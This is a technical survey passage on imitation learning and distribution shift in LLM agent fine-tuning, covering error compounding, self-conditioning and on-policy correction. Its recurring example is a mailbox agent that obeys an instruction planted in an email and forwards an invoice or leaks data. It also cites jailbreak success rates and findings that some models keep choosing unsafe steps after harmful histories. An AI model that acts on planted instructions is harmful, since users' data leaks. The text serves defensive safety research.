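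When the policy class doesn't contain the expert, the length of an episode can change which policy has the lowest log loss. Suppose the class contains only two policies, and the expert behaves oddly in one episode in a thousand. Policy A matches the expert exactly in normal episodes, but in the odd ones it gives each of the expert's actions a hundredth of the probability the expert does. Over 200 steps, its extra log loss averages $0.001 \times 200 \times \log 100 \approx 0.92$ per episode. Policy B gives every expert trajectory 0.61 times its proper probability, so its extra loss is about 0.49, and it departs from the expert in about 39% of episodes. SFT picks B, however much data it has. With 50 steps, A's extra loss would be 0.23 and SFT would pick A.

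If some policy in the class gives zero probability to something the expert does, a single demonstration of it rules that policy out, and $C$ can be infinite. The $\rho$-estimator avoids this problem by replacing the logarithm with a bounded function, so that a few strange trajectories can't outweigh all the others. Its $C$ stays constant however long the trajectories are. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information, but the method has to compare candidate policies with one another over whole trajectories, which is impractical for a large model.

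Rohatgi and colleagues found only limited gains from methods that need less computation. Any method that fits the policy by adding up a separate loss for each step has a $C$ of at least order $T$ in the worst case. This includes forward training, so querying the expert does not by itself remove the factor of $T$. However, the worst case they built has a mismatch of only $2^{-T}$, so its practical importance is unclear. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ far below $T$ for a simple family of sequence models with fixed features. With a vocabulary of two tokens, learning the sequence in blocks of $K$ steps reduces $C$ to about $T/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$. It is not known whether other online methods can avoid the factor of $T$.

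### Teachers beyond the student's reach

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested how much realizability matters for language models. They improved a model with reinforcement learning, then used the improved version as the expert for a fresh copy of the original. The copy has the same architecture as the expert, so it can represent it. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of math problems, SFT on the expert's answers matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

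The result changed when the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far more capable model that solves over 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math. After SFT, the 3-billion-parameter student performed well below this teacher and lost more of its earlier abilities. The task required single answers without tools, so the experiment doesn't cover an agent whose mistakes change its later inputs.

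Zhang and colleagues' explanation does not depend on episode length. In their worst case, each prompt has three possible replies. The teacher nearly always gives an excellent reply that the student cannot produce. The student can produce the other two, but only one of them is right, and the teacher gives that one once in every $C_e$ answers. The student learns only from those rare answers, so it needs about $C_e$ times as many demonstrations. In the mailbox, a strong teacher might recognize a planted line by working out that the request doesn't fit the user's plans. A small agent might manage only a cruder rule, such as never acting on instructions inside a message. If the teacher uses the cruder rule in one episode in 100, the agent could need about 100 times as much data to learn it.

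Letting the teacher judge the student's own replies can remove this bottleneck, but only if the teacher prefers those of the student's possible replies that lead to better results on the outcome of interest. Zhang and colleagues distilled each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same smaller student. One teacher raised the student's average score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the other raised it only to 27.1%.

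A student can also differ a lot from its teacher without doing much worse. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The two models' distributions of answer lengths alone differed by 30% in total variation, on a scale from 0 to 100%, while their accuracy differed by 5.5 points. The Hellinger bounds hold for every possible reward, so they can overestimate how much worse the student does on a particular one. For example, a small agent may decline a planted instruction in words its teacher would never use and be just as safe as the teacher.

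### When the demonstrations contain errors

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the expert is within the student's reach but unreliable. At each step, the demonstrator follows a clean expert with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. The learner has to match the clean expert. Even if it knows $\eta$ and the noise distribution, and the clean expert is deterministic, the number of demonstrations in the offline guarantee grows like

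$$(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert that the developer will accept. Sriraman and colleagues prove that some problems really do require exponential growth.

The reason is that errors in a demonstration affect everything after them. With $\eta = 0.1$, only about one demonstration in 194 has no errors in 50 steps, and only about one in 1.4 billion has none in 200. If the right action at a late step appears only when the earlier steps are free of errors, nearly all the data are useless for learning it. With constants dropped, the factor in the formula behaves as follows.

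| Error rate per step, $\eta$ | Factor at 50 steps | Factor at 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 240 | about 1.75 billion |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

Querying the same unreliable expert on the learner's own prefixes avoids the exponential growth. The expert's errors then corrupt individual labels but don't change the course of the episode, because the environment executes the learner's actions. The general online guarantee requires about $T^2\log|\Pi|/(\epsilon^2(1-\eta)^2)$ rounds.

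Online learning can need more rounds than offline learning needs demonstrations, because its formula contains $T^2$ and divides by $\epsilon^2$ rather than $\epsilon$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, leaving out constants and the shared $\log|\Pi|$, 50-step episodes need about 24,000 demonstrations offline and 31 million rounds online. The two are equal near 140 steps, and at 200 steps they are about 175 billion and 490 million. Online learning has a much better guarantee when the clean expert is deterministic, the noise spreads thinly over many actions and its rate isn't too high. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on $T$, even if the learner doesn't know the noise.

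Sriraman and colleagues also trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. Their noisy teacher had a 20% chance of corrupting each token and produced only noise after its first corruption. SFT learned nothing from this teacher, and neither did standard on-policy distillation, in which the student practices on its own randomly sampled outputs, even after more than a million interactions. On-policy distillation reached perfect accuracy when the student always wrote its most likely token during practice instead of sampling. With a clean teacher, SFT learned fastest.

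### What a safety editor knows and gets wrong

None of these papers studies safety edits, so applying them to a rewriter is inference. The theorem of Foster and colleagues requires demonstrations that come from running a single policy. A careful pipeline can meet that requirement by treating the agent and editor as one combined policy, which takes the agent's proposed action unless the editor objects, in which case it takes the editor's replacement. If the pipeline executes the replacement and lets the combined policy continue to the end, the record is a rollout of that policy, including the messages the agent opens after ignoring the planted line. The combined policy differs from the agent only where the editor objects, so a model of the same size can probably represent it. Fixed demonstrations could then be enough, provided that the developer also keeps the runs that needed no edit, because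 a dataset of only repaired failures would misrepresent how the combined policy handles ordinary mail.

Edits based on hindsight break realizability because they depend on information the agent doesn't have. An editor who has read the whole run knows that it ended in a leak, and a developer who planted the line knows which message holds it. Suppose the editor uses this knowledge to have the agent skip the second message. The agent sees only a list of ordinary subject lines, and no policy can identify the message to skip from that list, however large the model. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that a student who copies a teacher with private information learns the teacher's average behavior, which can amount to choosing at random. This mailbox agent would learn to skip messages arbitrarily.

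Practice can sometimes make up for information that the expert had and the learner lacks. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) finds that, without this information, offline methods can produce policies that merely repeat their earlier actions. On-policy methods that use the full history can eventually match the expert, if the history reveals what the learner was missing and the learner can recover from early mistakes. The second condition excludes mistakes that can't be undone, such as leaking a password. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found in simulated walking tasks that the choice between copying a privileged expert and using ordinary reinforcement learning depends on how random the hidden dynamics are. A simpler precaution in safety editing is to show the editor only the prefix that the agent had. Hindsight is probably the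 more common fault there, because the editor usually starts from a run that somebody already knows went wrong.

Bad edits look less damaging than the figure of 1.75 billion suggests, as long as edits are rare. If an editor changes one step in each 50-step run and gets a tenth of those changes wrong, about 10% of the runs contain an editing error. If every step had a 10% error rate, 99.5% of the runs would contain one. With only one vulnerable step per run, the amount of data needed should grow by a factor of only about $1/0.9$. A model that rewrites every step is closer to the setting that Sriraman and colleagues study, and its error rate matters much more in long runs.

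Even rare bad edits affect the agent, because SFT copies them along with the good ones. An agent that samples its actions would repeat the bad choice about a tenth of the time at the affected step. Always taking the most likely action would filter out scattered errors, but not those of an editor who consistently misses one kind of attack, such as instructions hidden in an attachment. Sriraman and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the noise, a learner may be unable to tell the clean expert from the noisy one. DAgger would not correct the editor's consistent errors either if the same editor answered its queries.

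## Whether language models get worse after their own mistakes

The quadratic bound assumes that a learner may do anything after its first mistake. A language model might instead carry on almost as well as before, in which case a mistake would do little harm beyond the step where it happened. Before language agents were common, researchers on text generation studied which of these is closer to the truth. They worried about *exposure bias*, the mismatch between training a sequence model on correct prefixes and having it continue from its own.

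### Two early measurements that disagree

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied the imitation bound directly to text. Let an oracle stand for correct writing. The model's error at a prefix is the KL divergence between the oracle's next-token distribution and the model's. Write $\epsilon_l$ for the average error over the first $l$ positions of correct text, and $R_l$ for the total error over the first $l$ positions of text that the model writes itself. Then

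$$\text{accumulated error} = \frac{R_l}{\epsilon_l}, \qquad \text{excess error} = \frac{R_l - l\,\epsilon_l}{l\,\epsilon_l}.$$

If mistakes don't lead to more mistakes, the accumulated error is $l$ and the excess is zero. In the worst case the accumulated error is $l^2$.

They tested the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the oracle. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically, but the increase was modest. Error was 61% higher than expected without accumulation when the model always wrote its most likely token, 39% higher when it sampled normally, and 25% higher when it sampled with extra randomness. In the worst case, error over 512 tokens would be 512 times the amount expected without accumulation.

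Perplexity, the usual score for how well a model predicts held-out text, doesn't capture this growth because it is computed only on correct prefixes. It is the same for every way of choosing tokens, although the excess ranged from 25% to 70%. Arora and colleagues report that log perplexity correlates at 0.9997 with the average error per step but only 0.40 with $R_l/l$. Those correlations compare different lengths of text from one model, so they don't show that perplexity would rank two models wrongly. The SFT loss on edited trajectories doesn't capture the growth either, for the same reason.

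An earlier study had found almost nothing to worry about. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should continue real text much better than its own. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia a 20-token prompt and then a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, either real or written by the model, and computed two ratios:

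- EB-M divides the quality of the model's continuation after real prefixes by its quality after the model's own prefixes.
- EB-C divides the distance between the model's next-word distribution and the true one after the model's own prefixes by the same distance after real prefixes. To know the true distribution, they used a large model as the source of the data and trained a smaller one on its output.

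A ratio above 1 indicates exposure bias. EB-M stayed at or below about 1.01, EB-C was mostly 1.01 or 1.02, and neither grew with the length of the prefix. Human raters saw gaps of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text.

The ratios could detect damage, since shuffling the words of a real prefix raised EB-C to about 1.9. But when the model wrote more text after the shuffled words, the damage shrank as that text got longer. He and colleagues call this self-recovery, and it would stop a mistake from compounding. A low ratio doesn't mean the model writes well, though. As they note, a model that ignores its prefix altogether has no exposure bias.

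Length probably explains much of the disagreement. The excess that Arora and colleagues measured grows roughly linearly with length, so if it reaches 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% at 60. The study by He and colleagues also did not use the decoding methods that gave the largest excess. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few passages that go badly wrong can dominate a total, whereas the distances in EB-C are capped. Neither study used tasks with right answers, so neither could count ordinary mistakes.

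### Errors planted in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task so simple that every mistake is obvious. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model is given one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong.

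*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes another kind of failure, in which an early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in the agent's working files and makes the result wrong even if every later step is done properly. In the running sum, an inherited error doesn't count again, so a falling score means that the model is making *new* mistakes.

When the models answered without reasoning, nearly all were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on.

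This could have happened just because the context was getting longer. To test that, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length explains part of the drop. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which shows that the errors themselves also lower accuracy, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

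Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone hardly affected them, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. If a transcript is full of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment doesn't test it.

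Self-conditioning can make an agent slip more often without making it useless. The earlier agent slips with probability 1% at each of 50 steps, which gives an expected 0.5 slips. If the probability rises to 10% after the first slip, the expected number rises to about 1.4.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not get worse after their own mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right and not just to continue the text. It may also help that the models drop their old reasoning from the context and work through each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

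Other remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned, and asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results. Cutting the context down to the most recent turns helped, but the task was a running sum, which requires only the last total, whereas a mailbox agent may need to remember what it did 30 steps ago.

### Where reasoning does not help

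Reasoning models are less robust when their context contains a wrong attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each one before writing a new solution. The table shows average accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
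|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the model family that did not get worse after its own mistakes in the running sum. The results probably differ because the running sum contains only the answers to earlier turns, while a draft is a worked solution that the model can borrow from. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. The drafts came from the strongest open models on each task, so the model under test often had not written them. But GPT-OSS-20B also got steadily worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

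In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns and then asked the same question again. Performance fell by 38% in math and 40% in coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller open models, it fell by a further 14% or more as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measures how a yes or no in the model's previous turn shifts its answer even when the next question is different.

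However, models can often still reach the right answer after a single mistake, although a history full of mistakes is much harder for them to ignore. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes reasoning that led to a correct answer, plants an error in one step, and makes the model continue from there. The model still reached the right answer in 72% of cases, correcting the error in 27% and carrying on as if it weren't there in 45%.

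### Agents that repeat a failed call

Unlike a model doing arithmetic, an agent usually gets feedback on its mistakes, because tools return error messages. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this feedback helps six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with 12 tools. The probability of the wrong call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the transcript showed that call and its error message.

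Most of the rise comes from copying. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement left 83% of the effect, so the models were not just misreading the message. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt and trying again produced the most exact repeats, because an agent that always writes its most likely call will write the same one in the same context. Within each family the larger model copied less, but the experiment can't show whether large models copy at all.

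A misleading history can also cause an agent to make mistakes it would otherwise avoid. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) corrupted the earlier turns of tool-use tasks, and 32.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's correct decisions became wrong.

Records of agents acting freely give less clear evidence than experiments with planted histories. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports errors in 79% and 96% of Qwen3-8B's runs on two tool-use benchmarks, with limited recovery. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, but warn that such judgments are subjective. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 agent steps. On customer-service tasks, 48% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, against 8% in successful runs. Their labeling rule also marks later steps as wrong if they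 depend on an earlier error, so the share of wrong steps would rise even if the agent made no new mistakes. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that errors compound.

### Unsafe acts need their own measurement

These results all concern mistakes, and an unsafe act is often not a mistake in this sense. For example, the mailbox agent that forwards the invoice writes a valid tool call. The findings on accuracy make it plausible that forwarding one invoice would make the agent more likely to forward the next, but they don't establish whether it does.

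*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) is a closer test. Each of its 100 scenarios lists three harmful actions already taken and offers four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios, or 47% when the options came in other orders. Sonnet 4.6 was also among the models that Nam and colleagues tested, which as a group lost much of their accuracy after wrong answers. A model from such a group can therefore still choose safe steps after unsafe ones.

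These were hand-written histories with a single choice at the end and reasoning turned off, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt. The runs with the neutral prompt also had no safe histories for comparison, so the 76% doesn't show how much the earlier harmful actions contributed. The quantity a developer needs is a difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{unsafe}} = P(\text{unsafe act} \mid \text{unsafe history}) - P(\text{unsafe act} \mid \text{safe history of equal length}).$$

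Training on rewritten demonstrations could leave this difference large. The editor removes the unsafe act, so every later prefix in the training data shows only safe behavior. Training may make the first unsafe act rarer, but the agent gets no practice at stopping after one. Its overall rate of unsafe acts could then be low even if one unsafe act would usually lead to another.

Adding unsafe acts to the histories by hand may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that supervised training on planted errors carried over poorly to a model's own errors. Nam and colleagues had more success planting errors during reinforcement learning, which improved performance in bad contexts by 43% to 60% over reinforcement learning without planted errors. Both results are about accuracy rather than safety.

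A developer could test the mailbox agent with two 40-step logs that differ only in whether the agent forwarded an invoice at step 4. The next message in both would contain a new planted instruction, and the developer would count how often the agent obeys it in each case, both before and after fine-tuning.

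## Measuring how far edited trajectories lie from the agent's own behavior

Before training on edited runs, a developer can check how closely the edits resemble what the agent would have written itself. The check that takes the least compute is measuring the probability that the agent assigns to the edited text.

### How probable the agent finds an edit

Suppose the editor replaces the forwarding call in the mailbox run with a passage of 40 tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_{40}$. The developer feeds the agent the prefix $s$ and the passage, and adds up the log-probabilities:

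$$\log \pi(y \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{40} \log \pi(y_t \mid s, y_{<t}).$$

If the 40 tokens of an edited passage have an average log-probability of −2.5, the total is −100. If the agent's own text averages −0.4 per token, a typical passage of the same length totals −16. The edited passage is then $e^{84}$, or about $3 \times 10^{36}$, times less likely than the typical one, so the agent would almost never write it by chance. The agent might still make the same decision fairly often, because it could ignore the planted instruction in many other wordings.

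The average also doesn't show which tokens are improbable. All 40 tokens could have a probability of about 8%, which would suggest an unfamiliar style throughout. Or 32 of them could be ordinary for the agent, with a log-probability of −0.4, and the other eight could each have a probability of about 1 in 54,000. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared training answers with models' own answers to the same questions and found something like the second pattern. Most tokens looked alike in both sets, and a few outliers determined the total. The paper attributes the outliers to style, such as the choice of connecting words. In software agents' trajectories, however, *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that the improbable tokens were a mixture of style and important actions.

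A token can also be improbable simply because the agent has many good options at that point. Zhang, Liu and colleagues correct for this by adding the entropy $H[p_t]$, the average of $-\log p_t$ over the tokens that the model itself would choose:

$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(y_t) + H[p_t].$$

On the agent's own samples, $\varphi_t$ averages zero. Its total over the 40-token edit is −84 if the entropy is 0.4 per token, but only −20 if the entropy is 2.0. For text from another source $q$, the average of $\varphi_t$ is given as $-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, but this holds only when $q$ and $p$ have the same entropy. An editor that is more predictable than the agent can therefore score too high. If the agent gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the editor always picks the first, $\varphi_t$ is +0.16, so the edit looks more typical of the agent than the agent's own writing.

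### Importance ratios and the two directions of KL divergence

An importance ratio compares the agent's probability for a text with the probability under the policy $\pi_e$ that wrote it:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_e(y \mid x)}.$$

In principle, weighting each example by its ratio makes averages over off-policy data match averages over the agent's own behavior. But if the editor's log-probability for the 40-token passage also averages −0.4 per token, the passage's weight is $e^{-84}$, which effectively removes it from the average. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Gap* that when two policies are far apart, the weights become so uneven that the estimates are unstable.

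A human editor has no token probabilities to put in the denominator. *Mind the Gap* sets the denominator to 1, even though its data come from models and written solutions, so the ratio becomes the agent's own probability for each token. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) weights tokens the same way, so it trains least on the tokens to which the agent gives the lowest probability, which can be the most important ones in a safety edit. After Li, Liang and colleagues used DFT to train a 4-billion-parameter model on software trajectories, it solved 40 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 54 before training.

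KL divergence averages the logarithm of such a ratio. The forward direction samples actions from the editor or teacher, and the reverse direction samples them from the agent:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_e}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_e(a \mid s)}\right].$$

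The table works out both for two choices in the mailbox, each treated as a simple yes or no.

| Action | Agent's probability | Teacher's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the invoice | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 3.47 |
| Warn the user | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL is large when the agent does something that the teacher avoids, so it is suited to detecting unsafe acts. It is much less sensitive to good behavior that the agent lacks. In the second row, reverse KL cannot exceed about 0.69 no matter how rarely the agent warns the user, while forward KL can grow without limit.

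Forward KL is also easier to compute. When the target is one fixed text, forward KL reduces to the negative log-probability of that text, which is the SFT loss. Reverse KL requires the teacher's probabilities for whatever the agent writes, and a human editor cannot supply them.

Both formulas describe a single prefix $s$, so the result also depends on which prefixes the developer averages over.

### Student and expert histories drift apart

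Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the prefixes themselves in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained with SFT on the expert's trajectories. The researchers collected 50 rollouts per model on 10 randomly chosen bug-fixing tasks.

At each turn, an embedding model converted the whole history so far into 4,096 numbers, with similar histories getting similar numbers. Lauffer and colleagues drew groups of 10 embeddings, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group, and averaged the Fréchet distance over all pairs of a student group and an expert group. For Gaussians with means $\mu_S, \mu_E$ and covariances $\Sigma_S, \Sigma_E$, the squared distance is

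$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_E \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right).$$

The distance grows when the two groups have different centers or spread out differently. For both students, it dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. KL divergence between the Gaussians showed a similar trend. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low throughout.

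That baseline makes it unlikely that sampling noise produced the rise. The absolute values are less reliable, because a Gaussian fitted to 10 points captures variation in at most nine of 4,096 directions and misses most of the real spread. Each embedding covers the entire history, so early differences remain and later ones add to them. The rise therefore doesn't show that the students disagreed with the expert more at each new turn.

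The distance between embeddings can be large for a harmless detour and small for a harmful act. A student that finds the same bug by a different route may be far from the expert, while a single "message forwarded" in a history of 30 turns might barely change the embedding. Lauffer and colleagues measured only students trained by plain imitation, so their curves cannot show whether a student that stays closer to the expert also fixes more bugs.

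### Reverse KL on the student's own runs

Li and colleagues, who put SFT, DAgger, distillation and RL into one objective, also tracked a 4-billion-parameter student's reverse KL from its 30-billion-parameter teacher during training. For each measurement, they had the student attempt 100 software tasks once each and averaged the token-level reverse KL over the contexts it visited.

Under SFT, the average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Li and colleagues attribute this rise to covariate shift. Under their two DAgger-like methods, in which student and teacher share each episode, the average fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

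Distance was only loosely related to success. On a fixed set of 100 test tasks, the SFT student fell from a peak of 20% solved to 19%. The on-policy distillation student also had a distance near 0.126 early in its training, but solved only 13%. The student trained with turn-by-turn DAgger improved from 20% to 26% while its distance hardly changed.

The rebound could also have a simpler cause. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, found a similar fall and rise without covariate shift. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and used its loss on held-out reference solutions to estimate *policy-label divergence*, the forward KL from the training targets to the current model.

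| Training step | ARC-Challenge | MATH | Held-out loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 48.1% | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 59.1% | 52.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 52.3% | 56.5% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 49.5% | 61.2% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 45.2% | 62.4% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Here the model predicts each token after a correct prefix, so its own mistakes cannot affect the loss. Overfitting to the training solutions is enough to explain the rise, and it could also have contributed to the rebound under SFT. Measuring reverse KL on a fixed set of prefixes as well as on the student's own would help separate the two causes.

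### When distance predicts forgetting

Khan and colleagues argue that the growing mismatch makes the model forget what it could do before. Their table supports this only weakly. The ARC-Challenge score fell by 14.6 points in the first 1,000 steps, while the held-out loss was still improving, and by only 7.1 points in the next 4,000. Accuracy on MATH kept rising while the held-out loss more than doubled.

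Their remedy, Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS), saves 10 checkpoints from an ordinary SFT run and has each one answer the training questions. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the reference answer a quarter of the time and on a random checkpoint's answer otherwise. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 81.1% on MATH, against 80.3% with SFT. Its ARC-Challenge score fell from 80.5% to 79.2%, while SFT lowered it to 42.7%. In a small tool-use trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, TMS scored 67.9 and SFT 66.2.

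TMS doesn't check the checkpoints' answers. In the mailbox, early checkpoints would often still forward the invoice, so most of the training targets could contain the behavior the edits were meant to remove. Khan and colleagues warn that the mixture can pass on harmful patterns from the original model, so a version of TMS meant for safety would need to filter the checkpoints' answers.

Among the methods compared, models that moved further from the original in KL divergence forgot more. This forgetting can include safety habits. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, attacks succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter model 89.4% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 82.9% after TMS. The test used held-out jailbreak prompts, not agent tasks. The comparison also leaves out the original model, so it doesn't show how much either method reduced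 safety.

Distance might accompany forgetting without causing it. Li, Liang and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the software trajectories fixed and adding a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty reduced the distance but did not reliably preserve the model's other abilities. With a different method, which limits the size of each update, the model stayed closest to the original but learned the least about the target task.

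### Rewriting targets in the model's own words

Another approach changes the targets before training starts. For each math problem, *Mind the Gap* samples 10 answers from the model and uses a correct one as the target. If all 10 are wrong, the model reads the reference solution and makes 10 more attempts in its own words. If those also fail, the reference solution becomes the target. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 48,000 problems.

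| Outcome | Problems | Log-probability of reference | Log-probability of new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided | 28,752 | −184 | −83 |
| Solved after reading the reference | 11,620 | −281 | −259 |
| Not solved | 7,634 | −296 | Reference kept |

These figures appear to be totals over whole solutions, so shorter answers may account for some of the change. Even so, the model's unaided solutions raised the log-probability by about 101, while its retold solutions raised it by only about 21. This is discouraging for safety editing because it starts from runs where the agent has already failed. If the agent sometimes behaves safely when it repeats the task, the developer can keep one of those runs. Otherwise, the edit resembles the second or third row.

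Training on the closer targets improved accuracy. Averaged over five math benchmarks, SFT on the references raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 21.7% to 23.2%, and SFT on the rewritten data raised it to 30.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the references lowered accuracy from 15.4% to 11.4%, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it from 15.4% to 19.1%.

However, the size of the shift did not predict the size of the gain well. With DFT weighting, the Qwen model scored 36.6% when trained on the references. Replacing only the references for problems it solved unaided raised this to 38.8%, and replacing only those for problems it solved after reading the reference raised it to 38.4%. There were less than half as many of these retold solutions, and they had shifted about a fifth as far, but they helped almost as much.

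### Training the rewriter itself

A retold solution may be probable when the reference is in the prompt, but the trained model will see only the question. This is the same difficulty that hidden safety instructions create. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, therefore trained a rewriter with reinforcement learning and scored its output under the original model $\pi_0$ with only the question $x$ in view. For a rewrite $\tilde y$, the score starts from the average loss per token,

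$$\ell(x, \tilde y) = -\frac{1}{|\tilde y|} \sum_{t} \log \pi_0(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}).$$

The rewriter receives a higher reward when a rewrite has a lower loss than its other rewrites of the same problem, and an additional reward when those rewrites vary. But it receives no reward unless the final answer is right and a language model judges the reasoning sound. When a rewrite fails this check, the reference stays in the training set.

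The table shows average scores on math, the subject of training, followed by scores on general benchmarks with the math removed. The last column shows results for the model trained directly with RL on math problems.

| Model | Before training | SFT on references | *Mind the Gap* | Trained rewriter | Direct RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.4 / 27.3 | 15.4 / 22.6 | 12.9 / 24.4 | 15.1 / 25.9 | 12.9 / 25.9 |
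| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 / 45.2 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 19.8 / 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 / 40.5 | 15.4 / 32.8 | 14.6 / 34.4 | 16.5 / 37.6 | 13.6 / 36.3 |

The rewriter kept most of SFT's gain in math, or exceeded it, and lost less elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues trained a rewriter without the likelihood reward for the 3-billion-parameter model, the general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4, while the math score fell only from 21.1 to 20.7. Because only the reward changed, this is better evidence that closeness matters than a comparison between unrelated methods. The reward mainly protected the model's existing knowledge, not its performance on the new task.

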